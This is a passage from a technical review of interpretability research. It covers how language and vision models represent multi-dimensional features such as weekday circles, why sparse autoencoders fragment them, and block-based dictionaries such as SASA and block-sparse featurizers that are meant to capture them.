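Researchers found the plane for truth using labelled statements, but SAEs offer a way to look for such features without labels. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped SAE latents and found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, in calendar order, and the months in another. Much SAE research had assumed that one direction per feature was enough, but a circle needs two because one direction can only record a position along a line.

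### One two-dimensional feature or two features

Anyone can turn two unrelated features into a two-dimensional one by listing their values side by side. To exclude such pairs, Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates separates them into two parts, a and b, in one of these ways:

- The parts are independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). The latitude and longitude of place names might be an example.
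- The feature is a mixture. On some inputs b is always zero, and the other inputs occupy a separate region. Breeds of dog might be an example, if each breed has its own direction and only one is active at a time.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift does either. For instance, the coordinates of points on a circle are not independent, because the vertical coordinate must be zero when the horizontal one is at its maximum. The same holds after any rotation.

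Real activations are too noisy for a strict yes or no, so Engels and colleagues use two scores. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two coordinates over all rotations. (Mutual information measures how much one number reveals about another, and it is zero if they are independent.) The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit in a thin band around some line:

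M = max over v and c of P( |v·f + c| < ε √(average of (v·f + c)²) )

In this formula, f is the pair of coordinates, v is a direction, c is a shift, and ε is 0.1. Two features that are equally common and never occur together lie along two lines, so their mixture index is at least 0.5. Points spread evenly around a circle have a mixture index of about 0.22. For seven equally common points at the corners of a regular heptagon, it is 2/7, or 0.29, because no band defined by v, c and ε holds more than two corners. An irreducible feature should have a low mixture index and a high separability index.

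### Finding the circle

A sparsity penalty pushes an SAE to split a circle among separate latents. Suppose the circle has radius 1 and the SAE has two latents with perpendicular directions in the circle's plane. A point halfway between them needs a value of 0.71 from each, or 1.41 in total. A latent that points straight at it needs a value of only 1, so the penalty is lower when each part of the circle has its own latent. Engels and colleagues therefore reasoned that a large SAE would learn many latents in the same plane, with neighbouring latents pointing in similar directions.

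Besides using spectral clustering, they linked latents whose directions had a cosine above a threshold and treated each connected piece of the resulting graph as a cluster. If there were one latent for each day of the week, spaced evenly around a circle, neighbouring latents would be 51 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.62. The latents for Monday and Thursday would point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.90, but a threshold of 0.5 would still connect them through Tuesday and Wednesday.

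For each cluster, Engels and colleagues set all the other latents to zero and rebuilt the activations from that cluster alone. They then computed the two scores on pairs of principal components, the directions along which the rebuilt activations vary most. Among 1,000 clusters in GPT-2, a combination of the scores ranked the cluster for days 9th, years of the twentieth century 15th and months 28th, though months fell to 105th under a different combination. The researchers had already spotted these three clusters by eye, so the ranking is better evidence that the tests work than that they can find such clusters automatically.

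The circles usually appeared in the second and third components. The first component measured how strongly the feature was active, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

### Changing the day inside the model

To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues wrote prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and similar ones for months. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday prompts and 125 of 144 month prompts correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 and 10 correctly.

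They took the activations on the word for the starting day and reduced them to their first five principal components. A linear probe then mapped these to a point on a circle, with day j at

(cos(2πj/7), sin(2πj/7))

To turn Monday into Thursday, researchers moved the activation to Thursday's point on the circle representing the days of the week and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a Thursday prompt. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the last token of the prompt.

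The plane found by clustering latents also worked. At layer 8 of Mistral 7B, the average gap between the model's scores for the original answer and the new one was −2.01 with this plane and −2.58 with the probe's plane (lower means a stronger effect). Applied to layer 6 without refitting, the clustered plane still gave −2.32, but the probe's plane gave 0.03. The clustered plane therefore seems to be more stable than the one from the supervised probe.

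A dormant value like the one in the three-value network is less of a worry here, because a value that never varies contributes nothing to the principal components, so the probe could not have used it. But the experiment replaces only the starting day, so it shows that later layers can read the day from the circle, but not whether the model adds two days by moving around it. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites evidence from Feucht and colleagues that a model can represent a cyclic concept as a circle without using that circle to calculate.

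### Seven points or a continuous ring

Engels and colleagues also found that the phrase "very early on Monday" moved Mistral's activation slightly towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday. This suggested that the circle represents continuous time, with hours between the days.

Gupta and colleagues tested that idea in Llama-3.1-8B and found the same shifts. The shifts were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused similar-sized shifts. Almost all the variation due to clock time (99.8%) lay outside the weekday plane. They then asked the model to complete sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it the same distance along the time-of-day direction outside the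 plane changed the prediction by one to two hours.

Gupta and colleagues also moved the activation around the ring at layer 2 and recorded the model's output. The output changed little near each day and quickly between days, like a staircase with seven steps. The same movement at layer 28 changed the output smoothly, but little computation remains after that layer to turn the movement into steps. Part of the staircase comes from the model's scores for the weekday names, though a weaker version remained when they excluded those words.

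The researchers looked for other inputs that might fill the gaps in the circle. When a sentence was ambiguous between two days, the activation moved towards the centre of the circle instead of around it. In natural text, activations for the same day were widely scattered, but mostly because the preceding words shifted the activations for all seven days together.

Weekdays still need two dimensions, because seven points arranged in a circle span a plane. But a smooth curve drawn through the activations may pass through regions the model never uses. Weekdays are an unusually discrete concept, and Gupta and colleagues left continuous ones such as colour to later work.

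### Compact capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, describe three ways in which an SAE can represent a concept manifold.

In compact capture, a small fixed set of latents covers the whole manifold. If the smallest flat subspace that contains it has k dimensions, there is a set S of at most k latents such that

‖x − Σ zᵢ(x)Dᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every x on the manifold

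where the sum runs over the latents in S. A circle is a one-dimensional curve but spans a plane, so k is 2. ReLU latents can't take negative values, so two of them can manage this only if a constant shifts the circle into the region where both are positive.

In shattering, each latent covers one small region and stops firing when the activation moves to the next region. In dilution, several latents fire at every point and their regions overlap, so the manifold uses many more than k latents and no small set accounts for it. All three can give a low reconstruction error.

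Bhalla and colleagues used data with known answers to test how the number of active latents affects this. They made 48 shapes, six versions each of eight types such as circles, spheres and helices, and placed them in a 128-dimensional space. Each data point was the sum of points from four shapes. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents, varying the number active at once from 3 to 25. They then measured how much of each shape's variance a small set of latents could explain.

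Capture was best with about four active latents. With fewer, the SAE used the same latents for unrelated shapes and broke each shape up. With more, redundant latents fired at every point (dilution). Even at the best setting, capture was incomplete, because four of these shapes together span about ten dimensions on average and four latents cannot rebuild them all. The patterns of which latents fired together matched the true shapes most clearly with 8 to 16 active latents, so the best sparsity depends on what the researcher wants to recover.

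### What SAEs do in Llama

Bhalla and colleagues studied real activations from layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B for nine concepts, including colour, temperature, age and years. They trained SAEs of five designs, most with 64 to 256 active latents. Explained variance kept rising well after the number of latents had passed the dimension of the concept's subspace, so the SAEs were in the dilution regime. For years, some latents tracked the last digit, and so fired every ten years, while others tracked the decade.

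Labels on such latents can be correct without showing the larger structure. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary of the work from Goodfire, where many of its authors are based, gives the example of temperature. A latent labelled "Cold weather and its effects" fires at one end of the manifold, and another about extreme heat fires at the other. Neither label shows that both latents belong to one scale.

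Dilution could also explain why single latents often fail to reappear across training runs. When Bhalla and colleagues compared different SAEs, the latents' directions matched poorly, but their activations on a given manifold matched well. Gerasimov and colleagues similarly found that unstable latents can span a stable subspace, though their groups were much larger.

To recover the groups after training, they recorded only whether each latent fired (s = 1) or not (s = −1) and fitted an Ising model, which physicists devised to describe magnets:

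p(s) ∝ exp( Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ )

The number hᵢ accounts for how often latent i fires. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures the link between latents i and j when the others are held fixed. If A and B fire together only because both tend to fire with C, the coupling between A and B is near zero. Compact capture should give positive couplings, because the latents fire together. Shattering should give negative ones, because each latent excludes the others, and dilution should give both. The method therefore groups latents with strong couplings of either sign, then checks that each group's activity has few dimensions.

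On three latents each for colours, days and temperature, the couplings separated the concepts clearly, as did a simpler measure of how often one latent fires given that another does. The cosine between directions failed, although Engels and colleagues had used it successfully. Directions that span a plane together can be perpendicular, and latents for distant parts of a manifold can point in different directions. Nine latents make a small test, but in a larger search the couplings also recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and turned up a new one for measurement error in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues still call regrouping a workaround, because latents that respond to several things blur the couplings. (Other ways of clustering latents come later in the report.)

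### How many directions it takes to cover a feature

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, try to explain why training leads to fragments. Their first argument is geometric. Suppose a feature's activations have length t and can point anywhere in a subspace of d dimensions. The SAE may use at most k directions at a time and must rebuild every activation with an error of at most ε. For k smaller than d, the number of directions it needs is at least

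N ≥ C (t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

where C does not depend on ε. With k = 1 the exponent is d − 1, so the number grows exponentially with the dimension of the feature.

A circle illustrates the bound. If only one direction can be active at a time, each direction covers only the points close to its own line. Covering the whole circle takes 16 lines if the allowed error is 10% of the radius, and 158 if it is 1%. For a sphere in three dimensions the exponent is 2, so reducing the error tenfold multiplies the number of lines by about 100. Once k reaches d, the bound no longer applies, and d perpendicular directions reconstruct every point exactly.

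SAEs normally have dozens of active latents, so geometry alone doesn't force them to split a circle. The second argument is that the SAE's l1 sparsity penalty gives splitting a lower loss. This example uses the usual SAE loss, with the squared error halved and λ = 1, for a point at distance 10 from the centre, halfway between two perpendicular directions. Each coordinate is 7.07, and the penalty shrinks it by λ to 6.07, as in the lasso. The loss is 1 for the reconstruction error plus 12.14 for the penalty, or 13.14 in total. If one latent points straight at the point instead, its value shrinks from 10 to 9, and the loss is 0.5 for the reconstruction error plus 9 for the penalty, or 9.5 in total.

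Dalili and Mahdavi proved that this is a general problem. When d perpendicular directions are all active on a point, they leave an error of length λ√d, which an additional direction between them can reduce. If the SAE has a spare latent, turning it towards such a direction lowers the average loss, so the compact solution is not a minimum. They argue that adding directions keeps lowering the loss until every point is within an angle of about λ/t of some direction, which takes around (t/λ)^(d−1) latents.

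The proof covers one feature on its own. In a trained SAE, thousands of features compete for a limited number of latents, which should stop the process much earlier. TopK SAEs also have no l1 penalty, yet Bhalla and colleagues found dilution in them too, so the penalty cannot be the only cause.

The geometric argument also depends on the feature filling at least a patch of the sphere in its subspace. If weekdays are seven separate points, as Gupta and colleagues found, seven directions can represent them exactly, and reducing the error does not require more. Dalili and Mahdavi counted 9 directions for days and 16 for months in the clusters that Engels and colleagues found. These numbers are close to 7 and 12, so roughly one latent per day or month explains them about as well as a continuous circle split among many latents.

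### A dictionary of subspaces

Dalili and Mahdavi's alternative, called SASA, divides the latents into blocks, each of which is active or inactive as a whole. Block j has an encoder Eⱼ and a decoder Dⱼ with r directions. For an activation a, the model computes Eⱼa for every block, keeps the s blocks where this vector is longest, and adds up their contributions DⱼEⱼa. The group lasso also measures a block by the length of its vector. An active block counts as one of the s blocks wherever the activation points in its subspace, so having a separate direction for each part of a circle is no longer an advantage.

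The block size r still has to suit features of different dimensions. Training therefore minimises

‖a − â‖² + λ Σ ‖DⱼEⱼ‖*

The second term is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix acts along each of its main directions. The penalty pushes weak singular values to zero, much as the lasso does with weights, so training can remove dimensions that a block doesn't need.

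The penalty also discourages splitting a feature across blocks. A matrix that copies a plane exactly has two singular values of 1, so its penalty is 2. If two blocks each handle half of a circle, both need to copy the plane, and the total penalty is 4. For a single feature that fills the sphere in its subspace, with one active block, r at least d and a small enough λ, Dalili and Mahdavi proved that every best solution uses exactly one block, whose directions span the feature's subspace. The directions inside the block can be rotated freely.

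However, the penalty does not prevent a block from absorbing several features, because the penalty for copying two perpendicular planes is 4 whether one block copies both or two blocks copy one each.

### Results on GPT-2 and Mistral 7B

Dalili and Mahdavi trained SASA on half as many tokens as were used to train existing SAEs for the same models. The KL score in the table measures how closely the model's predictions match the originals when the reconstruction replaces the activation. The absorption score comes from the first-letter test of Chanin and colleagues, and a lower score is better.

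| | GPT-2, standard SAE | GPT-2, SASA | Mistral 7B, standard SAE | Mistral 7B, SASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 300 million | 150 million | 1 billion | 500 million |
| KL score | 98.0% | 97.0% | 93.2% | 95.3% |
| Variance explained | 99.1% | 98.8% | 96.7% | 98.6% |
| Active latents | 60 | 60 | 285 | 80 |
| Mean absorption | 37.2% | 6.6% | 24.0% | 18.3% |

SASA was better on every row for Mistral 7B. On GPT-2, it greatly reduced absorption but lost a little accuracy. These comparisons can't isolate the effect of the blocks, because other people had trained the standard SAEs differently.

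A fairer comparison on GPT-2 used the same data and number of tokens for every design. Mean absorption was 0.046 for SASA, 0.114 for a TopK SAE and 0.267 for a ReLU SAE. The TopK SAE has no blocks, so much of the improvement over the ReLU SAE doesn't require them, although blocks reduced absorption further. Automated interpretability scores were nearly the same, at 0.833 for SASA, 0.831 for TopK and 0.840 for a variant called BatchTopK. The experiment therefore supports the claim about absorption much better than the claim that SASA's units are easier to interpret.

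Halving the number of tokens matters in practice because running the language model takes most of the time. For a million tokens on Mistral 7B, collecting the activations took about 197 seconds, and the SAE's forward and backward passes took about 8. Dalili and Mahdavi also argue from theory that blocks need fewer examples, but their bounds don't establish this for circles. For a circle (d = 2), the number of examples a fragmented SAE needs grows roughly as t/ε, while the number that guarantees success for a block grows as (t/ε)². The fragmented SAE's requirement grows exponentially with d, but it clearly exceeds the block's only above three dimensions.

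Dalili and Mahdavi's main example of reduced splitting is a GPT-2 block of six directions that responds to days, months, years and seasons. The clusters from Engels and colleagues used far more directions, 35, for days, months and years. But because a word is rarely both a weekday and a month, the block may be a mixture of several features by the definition of Engels and colleagues, and the penalty does not prevent such mixtures. Dalili and Mahdavi plotted the block's activations and found the types of time word in different regions, which is equally consistent with a mixture and with a general feature for time.

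### How common such features are

The evidence so far does not show that most features need several dimensions. Engels and colleagues searched 1,000 clusters in GPT-2 and found few that they could interpret as multi-dimensional. They could not tell whether such features are rare, whether their clustering method missed them, or whether most have more than two dimensions and are harder to recognise.

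Bhalla and colleagues found geometric structure in all nine of their concepts, but they had chosen concepts whose values vary continuously or have an obvious structure. Five of the nine, including temperature, age and formality, vary along a single line or scale. Such a line is simpler than a circle or a surface, though it can still need more than one direction because it may bend through several dimensions of the activation space. The sample also provides little evidence about features such as a text being in Arabic, which may simply be present or absent.

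These results are also consistent with much of the older view. Engels and colleagues accept that their features are linear in the sense that each lies in a flat subspace and adds to the others. Goodfire considers single SAE directions useful for decomposing activations, as long as researchers remember the directions' limits.

A single direction is also easier to label because its latent's value has a fixed meaning. In a block, rotating the directions changes every value, so reading the texts on which one value is high reveals little about the feature. Dalili and Mahdavi acknowledge that finding the subspace does not show how the feature's values are arranged inside it, and they often had to inspect their blocks by hand.

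For weekdays, a block may not even give the shorter description. Seven separate latents need the name of a day and one number for its strength, whereas a block needs its own name and at least two numbers. The block has the advantage of recording that Tuesday lies between Monday and Wednesday, which seven separate labels leave out. It should save more on continuous features such as colour, where an SAE with single directions would have to keep adding latents to represent finer differences. (Block dictionaries for vision models, the subject of the next section, apply the same idea to images.)

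## Dictionaries built from blocks of directions in vision models

Vision models such as DINOv3, which learned from unlabelled images, cut an image into patches and produce one activation per patch. Some visual properties, such as the angle of a curve or how brightly a surface is lit, vary continuously, so they should suit a dictionary whose units are blocks of directions. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, built three such dictionaries, which they call block-sparse featurizers. They trained all three on synthetic data and on activations from DINOv3, and one of them also on the older image classifier InceptionV1 and the image generator SDXL.

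### Why the penalty falls on blocks

The starting assumption is that an activation is the sum of contributions from a few features:

a = Σ D_g z_g + noise

The sum runs over the active features. D_g holds r perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace of feature g, and z_g gives the feature's position in that subspace. For a circle, r is 2.

Suppose we know the directions and want the most probable positions for a given activation. Fel and colleagues assume that each feature is active with a small probability π, independently of the others, and that an active feature is equally likely to be anywhere within a distance R of zero. The noise is Gaussian with variance σ². Taking negative logarithms turns the product of these probabilities into a sum. The noise contributes the squared error. Each inactive feature contributes −log(1 − π), and each active one contributes −log π + log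 V, where V is the volume of the ball of radius R. The most probable positions therefore minimise

½‖a − Σ D_g z_g‖² + λ · (number of active blocks), where λ = σ² log(V(1 − π)/π)

Each active block adds a fixed penalty λ, wherever the point lies inside it, because the prior treats all positions in the block as equally likely. With π = 0.01, R = 10 and σ² = 0.1, a two-dimensional block has V = 314 and λ = 1.03, so activating it is worthwhile only if doing so lowers half the squared error by more than 1.03. For a three-dimensional block, λ is 1.29, so a larger block must reduce the error more.

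An SAE that pays for each active latent would charge a two-dimensional feature twice, which encourages the shattering described earlier.

The derivation requires each feature to lie in a low-dimensional flat subspace, but even a curve described by a single number may not lie in one. Fel and colleagues present the sum as a hypothesis about activations and don't claim that real activations satisfy it exactly.

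### Three variants

Finding the best set of active blocks is NP-hard, so the three variants use different approximations. All three allow negative coordinates, so a block can cover a whole circle centred at zero.

- The vanilla version has a freely learned encoder and keeps the k blocks with the longest vectors. This is close to SASA, the design by Dalili and Mahdavi, without the nuclear-norm penalty.
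- The Grassmannian version encodes with the same directions it uses to decode, so z_g = γD_gᵀa, where γ is a single learned number. It also keeps the k longest vectors. Training forces the directions in each block to stay perpendicular and of length 1.
- The group lasso version has no fixed k. It applies the group lasso's shrinking rule to each block's vector, with a learned threshold, and adds the group lasso penalty to the training loss.

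Chang and Krutsylo (2026), in *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)*, note that the released code for the group lasso version differs from this description by keeping every vector above the threshold at its full length instead of shortening it.

### Reading a block

For each patch, an SAE latent gives one number, while a block gives a code z_g with a length and a position. The length measures how strongly the feature is present, and the position shows which version of it is present. In a two-dimensional block, the codes (3, 4) and (−3, 4) represent different versions of the feature at the same strength, since both have length 5.

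The individual coordinates in a block have no fixed meaning. Rotating the block's axes by 90 degrees can turn (3, 4) into (−4, 3) without changing the length, 5, or the contribution to the activation. Fel and colleagues therefore use the principal components of a block's contributions over many patches as its axes. To display a block, they colour each patch by its position on the first three axes. One block responds to rabbit faces, and its colours separate the nose from the eyes.

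This partly solves the labelling problem with SASA's blocks, because the axes no longer depend on an arbitrary rotation. Someone still has to look at the images to work out what changes along each axis.

### Recovery on synthetic data

Fel and colleagues tested the three variants on synthetic data built from 128 known features in a 128-dimensional space. Half the features were line segments and half were shapes such as circles, spheres and helices. Each data point was the sum of points from four features. The researchers matched each feature to the block whose activity best predicted its presence, then computed R², the share of variance in the feature's true contribution that the block reproduced. For the SAE, they used as many of the best-fitting latents as the feature had dimensions.

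| Method | R² | R² after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle that knows the active subspaces | 0.99 | |
| Block-sparse featurizers | 0.93 to 0.97 | |
| SMixAE | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| TopK SAE | 0.53 | |
| MFA | 0.38 | 0.88 |

SMixAE and MFA are two other recent methods with multi-dimensional units. SMixAE restricts negative values and chooses its active units across a whole batch of data points. Allowing signed values and choosing the longest vectors for each data point raised SMixAE's score to 0.85.

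MFA's deeper problem is that it assumes each activation comes from a single component. Suppose one feature contributes (3, 0) and another (0, 4), so the activation is (3, 4). MFA reconstructs it roughly as a weighted average of what each component would produce alone, which is (1.5, 2) with equal weights. Summing the best-fitting components instead of averaging them raised the score to 0.88, but abandons the probability model behind MFA.

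These repairs are good evidence that adding contributions matters when the data are sums, but they can't show that a vision model's activations are sums, because Fel and colleagues generated the data from that assumption. They also reported each method at its best settings.

Chang and Krutsylo rebuilt the test and obtained 0.97 for the vanilla version, 0.93 for group lasso and 0.87 for the Grassmannian version. The first two match the original range, but the Grassmannian version, which Fel and colleagues used for most of their work on real models, falls below it.

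### Comparing description lengths

Fel and colleagues compared the designs on real activations by counting the bits needed to transmit an activation to a fixed accuracy. Real activations have no known correct answer to check the designs against, and reconstruction error can't rank them because it falls whenever the dictionary has more blocks, more active blocks or larger blocks.

To choose a target accuracy, measured by R², they rounded DINOv3's activations more and more coarsely and tested them with probes trained on the original activations. Performance on image classification and segmentation (labelling each region of an image) hardly dropped until R² fell to about 0.8. Depth estimation needed an R² of about 0.9 to keep 95% of its accuracy.

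For a dictionary of G blocks with k active, the total is

bits = log₂(ways to choose k of G) + coordinates + residual + dictionary/N

The first term specifies which blocks are active, and the second specifies the positions inside them. The residual is the part of the activation that the blocks don't reconstruct. The dictionary is counted once for all N activations.

Naming 10 active blocks out of 1,000 takes about 78 bits. If each block has three directions, an SAE with the same directions has 3,000 latents, and naming 30 active ones takes about 239 bits. The blocks save about 161 bits because one name covers three directions. But if the SAE needed only 10 of its 3,000 latents, naming them would take about 94 bits, and the saving would shrink to about 16 bits.

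When the permitted error was 20% of the variance, Grassmannian blocks described DINOv3's activations in fewer bits than an SAE for every combination of G and k. Blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest descriptions. For the vanilla version, the best size was one, two or three directions, depending on the setting. Fel and colleagues caution that description length changes little near the best block size and that only the general trend is reliable.

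Each comparison held G and k fixed, so the SAE had as many latents as the other dictionary had blocks. The first term, the number of bits used for naming, was therefore the same for both and does not explain this result. A dictionary with blocks of three had three times as many directions as the SAE, but it needed fewer bits in total because its smaller residual saved more bits than the extra coordinates and larger dictionary added.

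### How many dimensions a block uses

A block may use only some of its directions. Fel and colleagues measured how many it uses with the stable rank, which divides the block's total variation by the variation along its strongest direction. For a block with r directions, the stable rank is 1 if all the variation lies along one direction and r if it is spread evenly over all of them. On DINOv3, the average settled between two and four, even when blocks had 16 directions.

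The number of directions counted in a block depends on the measure. Effective rank, which gives more weight to weak directions, was about 60 to 66% of the available dimensions (roughly ten) for vanilla and Grassmannian blocks of size 16, and about 17% (fewer than three) for group lasso blocks. "Two to four" is therefore a reasonable estimate of the number of strong directions in a block, but many blocks also have weaker ones.

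It is also an average over blocks, and some blocks may mix unrelated features, as SASA's can.

Blocks also detected ImageNet classes better than SAE latents did. For each class, Fel and colleagues chose the best unit and fitted a direction within it. Some of this advantage is expected, because a block has several coordinates to fit and a latent has only one.

### The curve block in InceptionV1

InceptionV1 contains a family of curve-detecting neurons, each responding to a narrow range of orientations. SAE latents trained on the same layer fill most of the gaps between the neurons' ranges, but each latent also covers only a small range. Fel and colleagues found one Grassmannian block, with 16 directions, that stayed active at every orientation.

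They showed the network artificial curves at every angle θ and recorded the block's contribution. Because θ returns to its starting value after a full turn, the contributions form a closed loop, which they split into Fourier modes:

m(θ) = constant + Σ (A_n cos nθ + B_n sin nθ)

A_n and B_n are vectors, and each n is one mode. The first mode completes one cycle as the curve turns through 360 degrees, so it distinguishes every orientation. The second completes two cycles, so it is the same when the curve is rotated by 180 degrees. The third repeats every 120 degrees. These three modes account for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance, or 89% in total.

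Any closed loop can be written as a sum of such modes, so the higher ones might have come from noise or from the block itself. To check this, Fel and colleagues kept only the first mode of the input, replaced the rest with equally strong random noise, and passed the result through the same block. The second and third modes then held only 0.04% of the variance each, so the original higher modes reflect regular structure in the network's responses. They may still result from the neurons' narrow tuning, because a response that is high only near one angle is a sum of several modes.

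The curve's orientation is a single number, but each mode occupies its own plane, so the first three modes take up six dimensions. Fel and colleagues used blocks of three directions for most of their DINOv3 examples, and a block of that size could not have contained the whole curve.

On DINOv3, they searched for blocks that responded to lighting in rendered scenes where they controlled the sun's position. The length of one block's vector followed the object's brightness at every height of the sun, and another block followed the amount of shadow. Both responded to all twelve objects tested. However, length is a single number, so following brightness does not by itself require several dimensions.

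All of the evidence above is correlational. To test for causation, they set the position inside blocks of SDXL while it generated images. Changing the position in a block for pretzels produced different kinds of pretzel, and blocks for hats and coffee gave similar results. These results are example images, so they show that this control is possible but not how reliable it is.

### Training with blocks or grouping afterwards

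A researcher could also train an ordinary SAE and group its latents later, instead of training with blocks. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) compared the two approaches on its own variant of the synthetic test, again with 128 features and four active at a time. It tested only the Grassmannian version, with 256 blocks of three directions and four active blocks, against an SAE with the same number of parameters.

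They grouped the SAE's latents based on when the latents fire, using ValuePCA and, separately, partial correlation. Like the Ising couplings, partial correlation accounts for the remaining latents. The features were active independently of one another in one dataset, while some tended to occur together in the other.

| Mean R² | Independent features | Correlated features |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latents, ungrouped | 0.36 | 0.36 |
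| SAE grouped with ValuePCA | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| SAE grouped with partial correlation | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Block-sparse featurizer | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Grouping latents afterwards recovered much of the difference when features were independent. It did worse with correlated features, because latents for two features that often occur together look as if they belong to a single feature. The score for partial correlation fell much less than the score for ValuePCA. The featurizer's score did not change, since its training loss rewards good reconstruction and does not use the correlations directly.

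This favours training with blocks, though the settings suited them. The number of active blocks matched the number of active features, and three directions were enough for every shape. A researcher working on a real model doesn't know how many features are active or how many directions each one needs. Even with these settings, the score of 0.77 was well below what Fel and colleagues had reported.

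### Features that split across two blocks

To find out what was going wrong, Jerpelea and Ananthram trained the featurizer from ten seeds. Segments, spheres, helices and tori (ring shapes) usually ended up in one block, but other shapes did so only with some seeds. Every feature fitted into a single block for at least one seed, so none was impossible to capture. Features that needed more than one block to reach an R² of 0.8 almost always needed exactly two.

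Changing the size of the dictionary did not prevent splitting, which occurred with 128, 256 and 512 blocks, including the case with exactly one block per feature. Allowing more active blocks made splitting worse, and with eight active blocks every feature split.

The two blocks cover nearly perpendicular parts of the shape's subspace, unlike the latents of a shattered feature, which cover different regions of the shape. For a helix, one block might represent the circular motion and the other the position along the axis. Adding their contributions gives the full shape.

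Jerpelea and Ananthram followed 83 such pairs through training. Both blocks began to respond to the same feature at about the third pass through the data, when their subspaces overlapped about twice as much as random ones. The subspaces later moved apart until they were almost perpendicular. This may be because each block learns only from the data points on which it is active, which strengthens whatever distinguishes it from the other. The pair would reconstruct the feature best if both blocks were active together, but with four places for four features, this would leave out another feature. The researchers say they do not fully understand why the arrangement persists.

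Splits of this kind are hard to repair by comparing directions, because the two blocks share almost no directions. SASA's nuclear-norm penalty might not prevent these splits, because its value is the same whether perpendicular directions are in one block or in separate blocks.

### Mixed block sizes and Tournament Top-K

Fixed block sizes also cause the opposite error. When every block had three directions but many features needed only one, a single block sometimes combined three unrelated segments. Jerpelea and Ananthram therefore tried using 128 blocks with one direction, 38 with two and 90 with three.

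Training did not match the features to blocks of the right size. A selection rule that keeps the longest vectors favours larger blocks. For example, (2, 2, 2) has length 3.46, so it is selected over a one-dimensional block with the value 3. Dividing by the square root of the block size reduces 3.46 to 2, so the one-dimensional block is selected instead. On the synthetic data, this correction made training favour one-dimensional blocks far too often. Subtracting a penalty for each dimension also failed, as did replacing the selection rule with thresholds. An ideal assignment of features to blocks would have had a lower loss than equal-sized blocks. But gradient descent doesn't move a feature once it is established in a block, because moving it raises the loss for a long time.

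They had more success with splitting. For each data point, their selection rule, Tournament Top-K, goes through the blocks from the longest vector to the shortest. It accepts a block unless the block's overlap with one already accepted exceeds 0.1, in which case it skips the new block and records a win for the accepted one. It stops once it has k blocks.

At first this decision applies only to the current data point, because many pairs of blocks overlap early in training and later learn different features. If two blocks do share a feature, the rule sometimes uses one and sometimes the other, so each has to learn to reconstruct the whole feature alone, and their overlap rises. Once the overlap passes 0.5, the rule permanently assigns the feature to the block it has chosen more often, and excludes the other whenever both are candidates for the same data point again.

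On the correlated data, the share of well-recovered manifolds rose from 0.77 to 0.90. But the thresholds came from observing blocks on the same kind of synthetic data, so real activations might need different ones.

Splitting occurs in real models. When Jerpelea and Ananthram removed blocks from featurizers trained on DINOv3 and CLIP, another vision model, most features were spread over several blocks, so they had to remove quite a few at once to see the expected effect. They describe this experiment only briefly, but it is a reason to doubt that one block in DINOv3 usually corresponds to one whole feature.

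### Using object labels during training

Chang and Krutsylo tried to prevent splitting by training the dictionary with information about what belongs together. Their method, Guided Group Featurizers (GGF), starts from the vanilla version and uses COCO, a collection of photographs in which people have outlined the objects. GGF needs the outlines only during training.

For each category, such as birds, the method collects the activations of patches that show it. The strongest directions in these activations become the starting directions of one block. After a period of ordinary training, Chang and Krutsylo add two terms to the loss:

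loss = reconstruction + λ₁ · contrast + λ₂ · detection

The contrast term takes the average activation on an object and subtracts the average on patches without that category. One chosen block has to reproduce this difference. If the difference has length 10 and the block leaves an error of length 6, the contrast loss is 36/100, or 0.36. The detection term rewards a chosen block for having a longer vector on the object than elsewhere. The method adjusts λ₁ and λ₂ during training.

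To measure whether each block had a consistent meaning, they split the six images on which it responded most strongly into three pairs. An AI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, then judged whether the marked patches in each pair shared something specific, such as an object type, a part or a material. The model was not told which method had produced the images, and they took the majority answer from three separate runs. Every method had 75 blocks. Supervised vanilla uses the same two additional terms but starts from random directions and keeps the weights fixed.

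| Pairs with a specific shared meaning | Labels for all 75 categories | Labels for about half |
|---|---|---|
| GGF | 93.4% | 79.9% |
| Supervised vanilla | 67.9% | 72.8% |
| Vanilla, no labels | 59.9% | 60.4% |

SLiCS, which also uses labels and gives each category its own dictionary, scored 83.4% with all labels. The gap between GGF and supervised vanilla suggests that the starting directions matter a lot. A separate experiment with 4,096 blocks suggests the same for locating objects. The starting directions raised the score for ranking object patches above others from 52% to 69%, and all later additions raised it only to 75%.

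The coherence scores come from a majority vote over three runs of the same model. The runs are likely to share the model's biases, so the vote mainly removes random variation between them. Chang and Krutsylo repeated the review with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which gave lower scores overall but still put GGF first, so the ranking is more credible than the figure of 93.4%. Agreement between two AI models still doesn't show that people would see the same meanings. Both models also judged only each block's six strongest images, so a block could score well and still respond more weakly to unrelated things. The scores also depended on the wording of the question. When the reviewers looked for a theme that fitted at least five of the six images, GGF scored 99.4% and SLiCS 97.1%.

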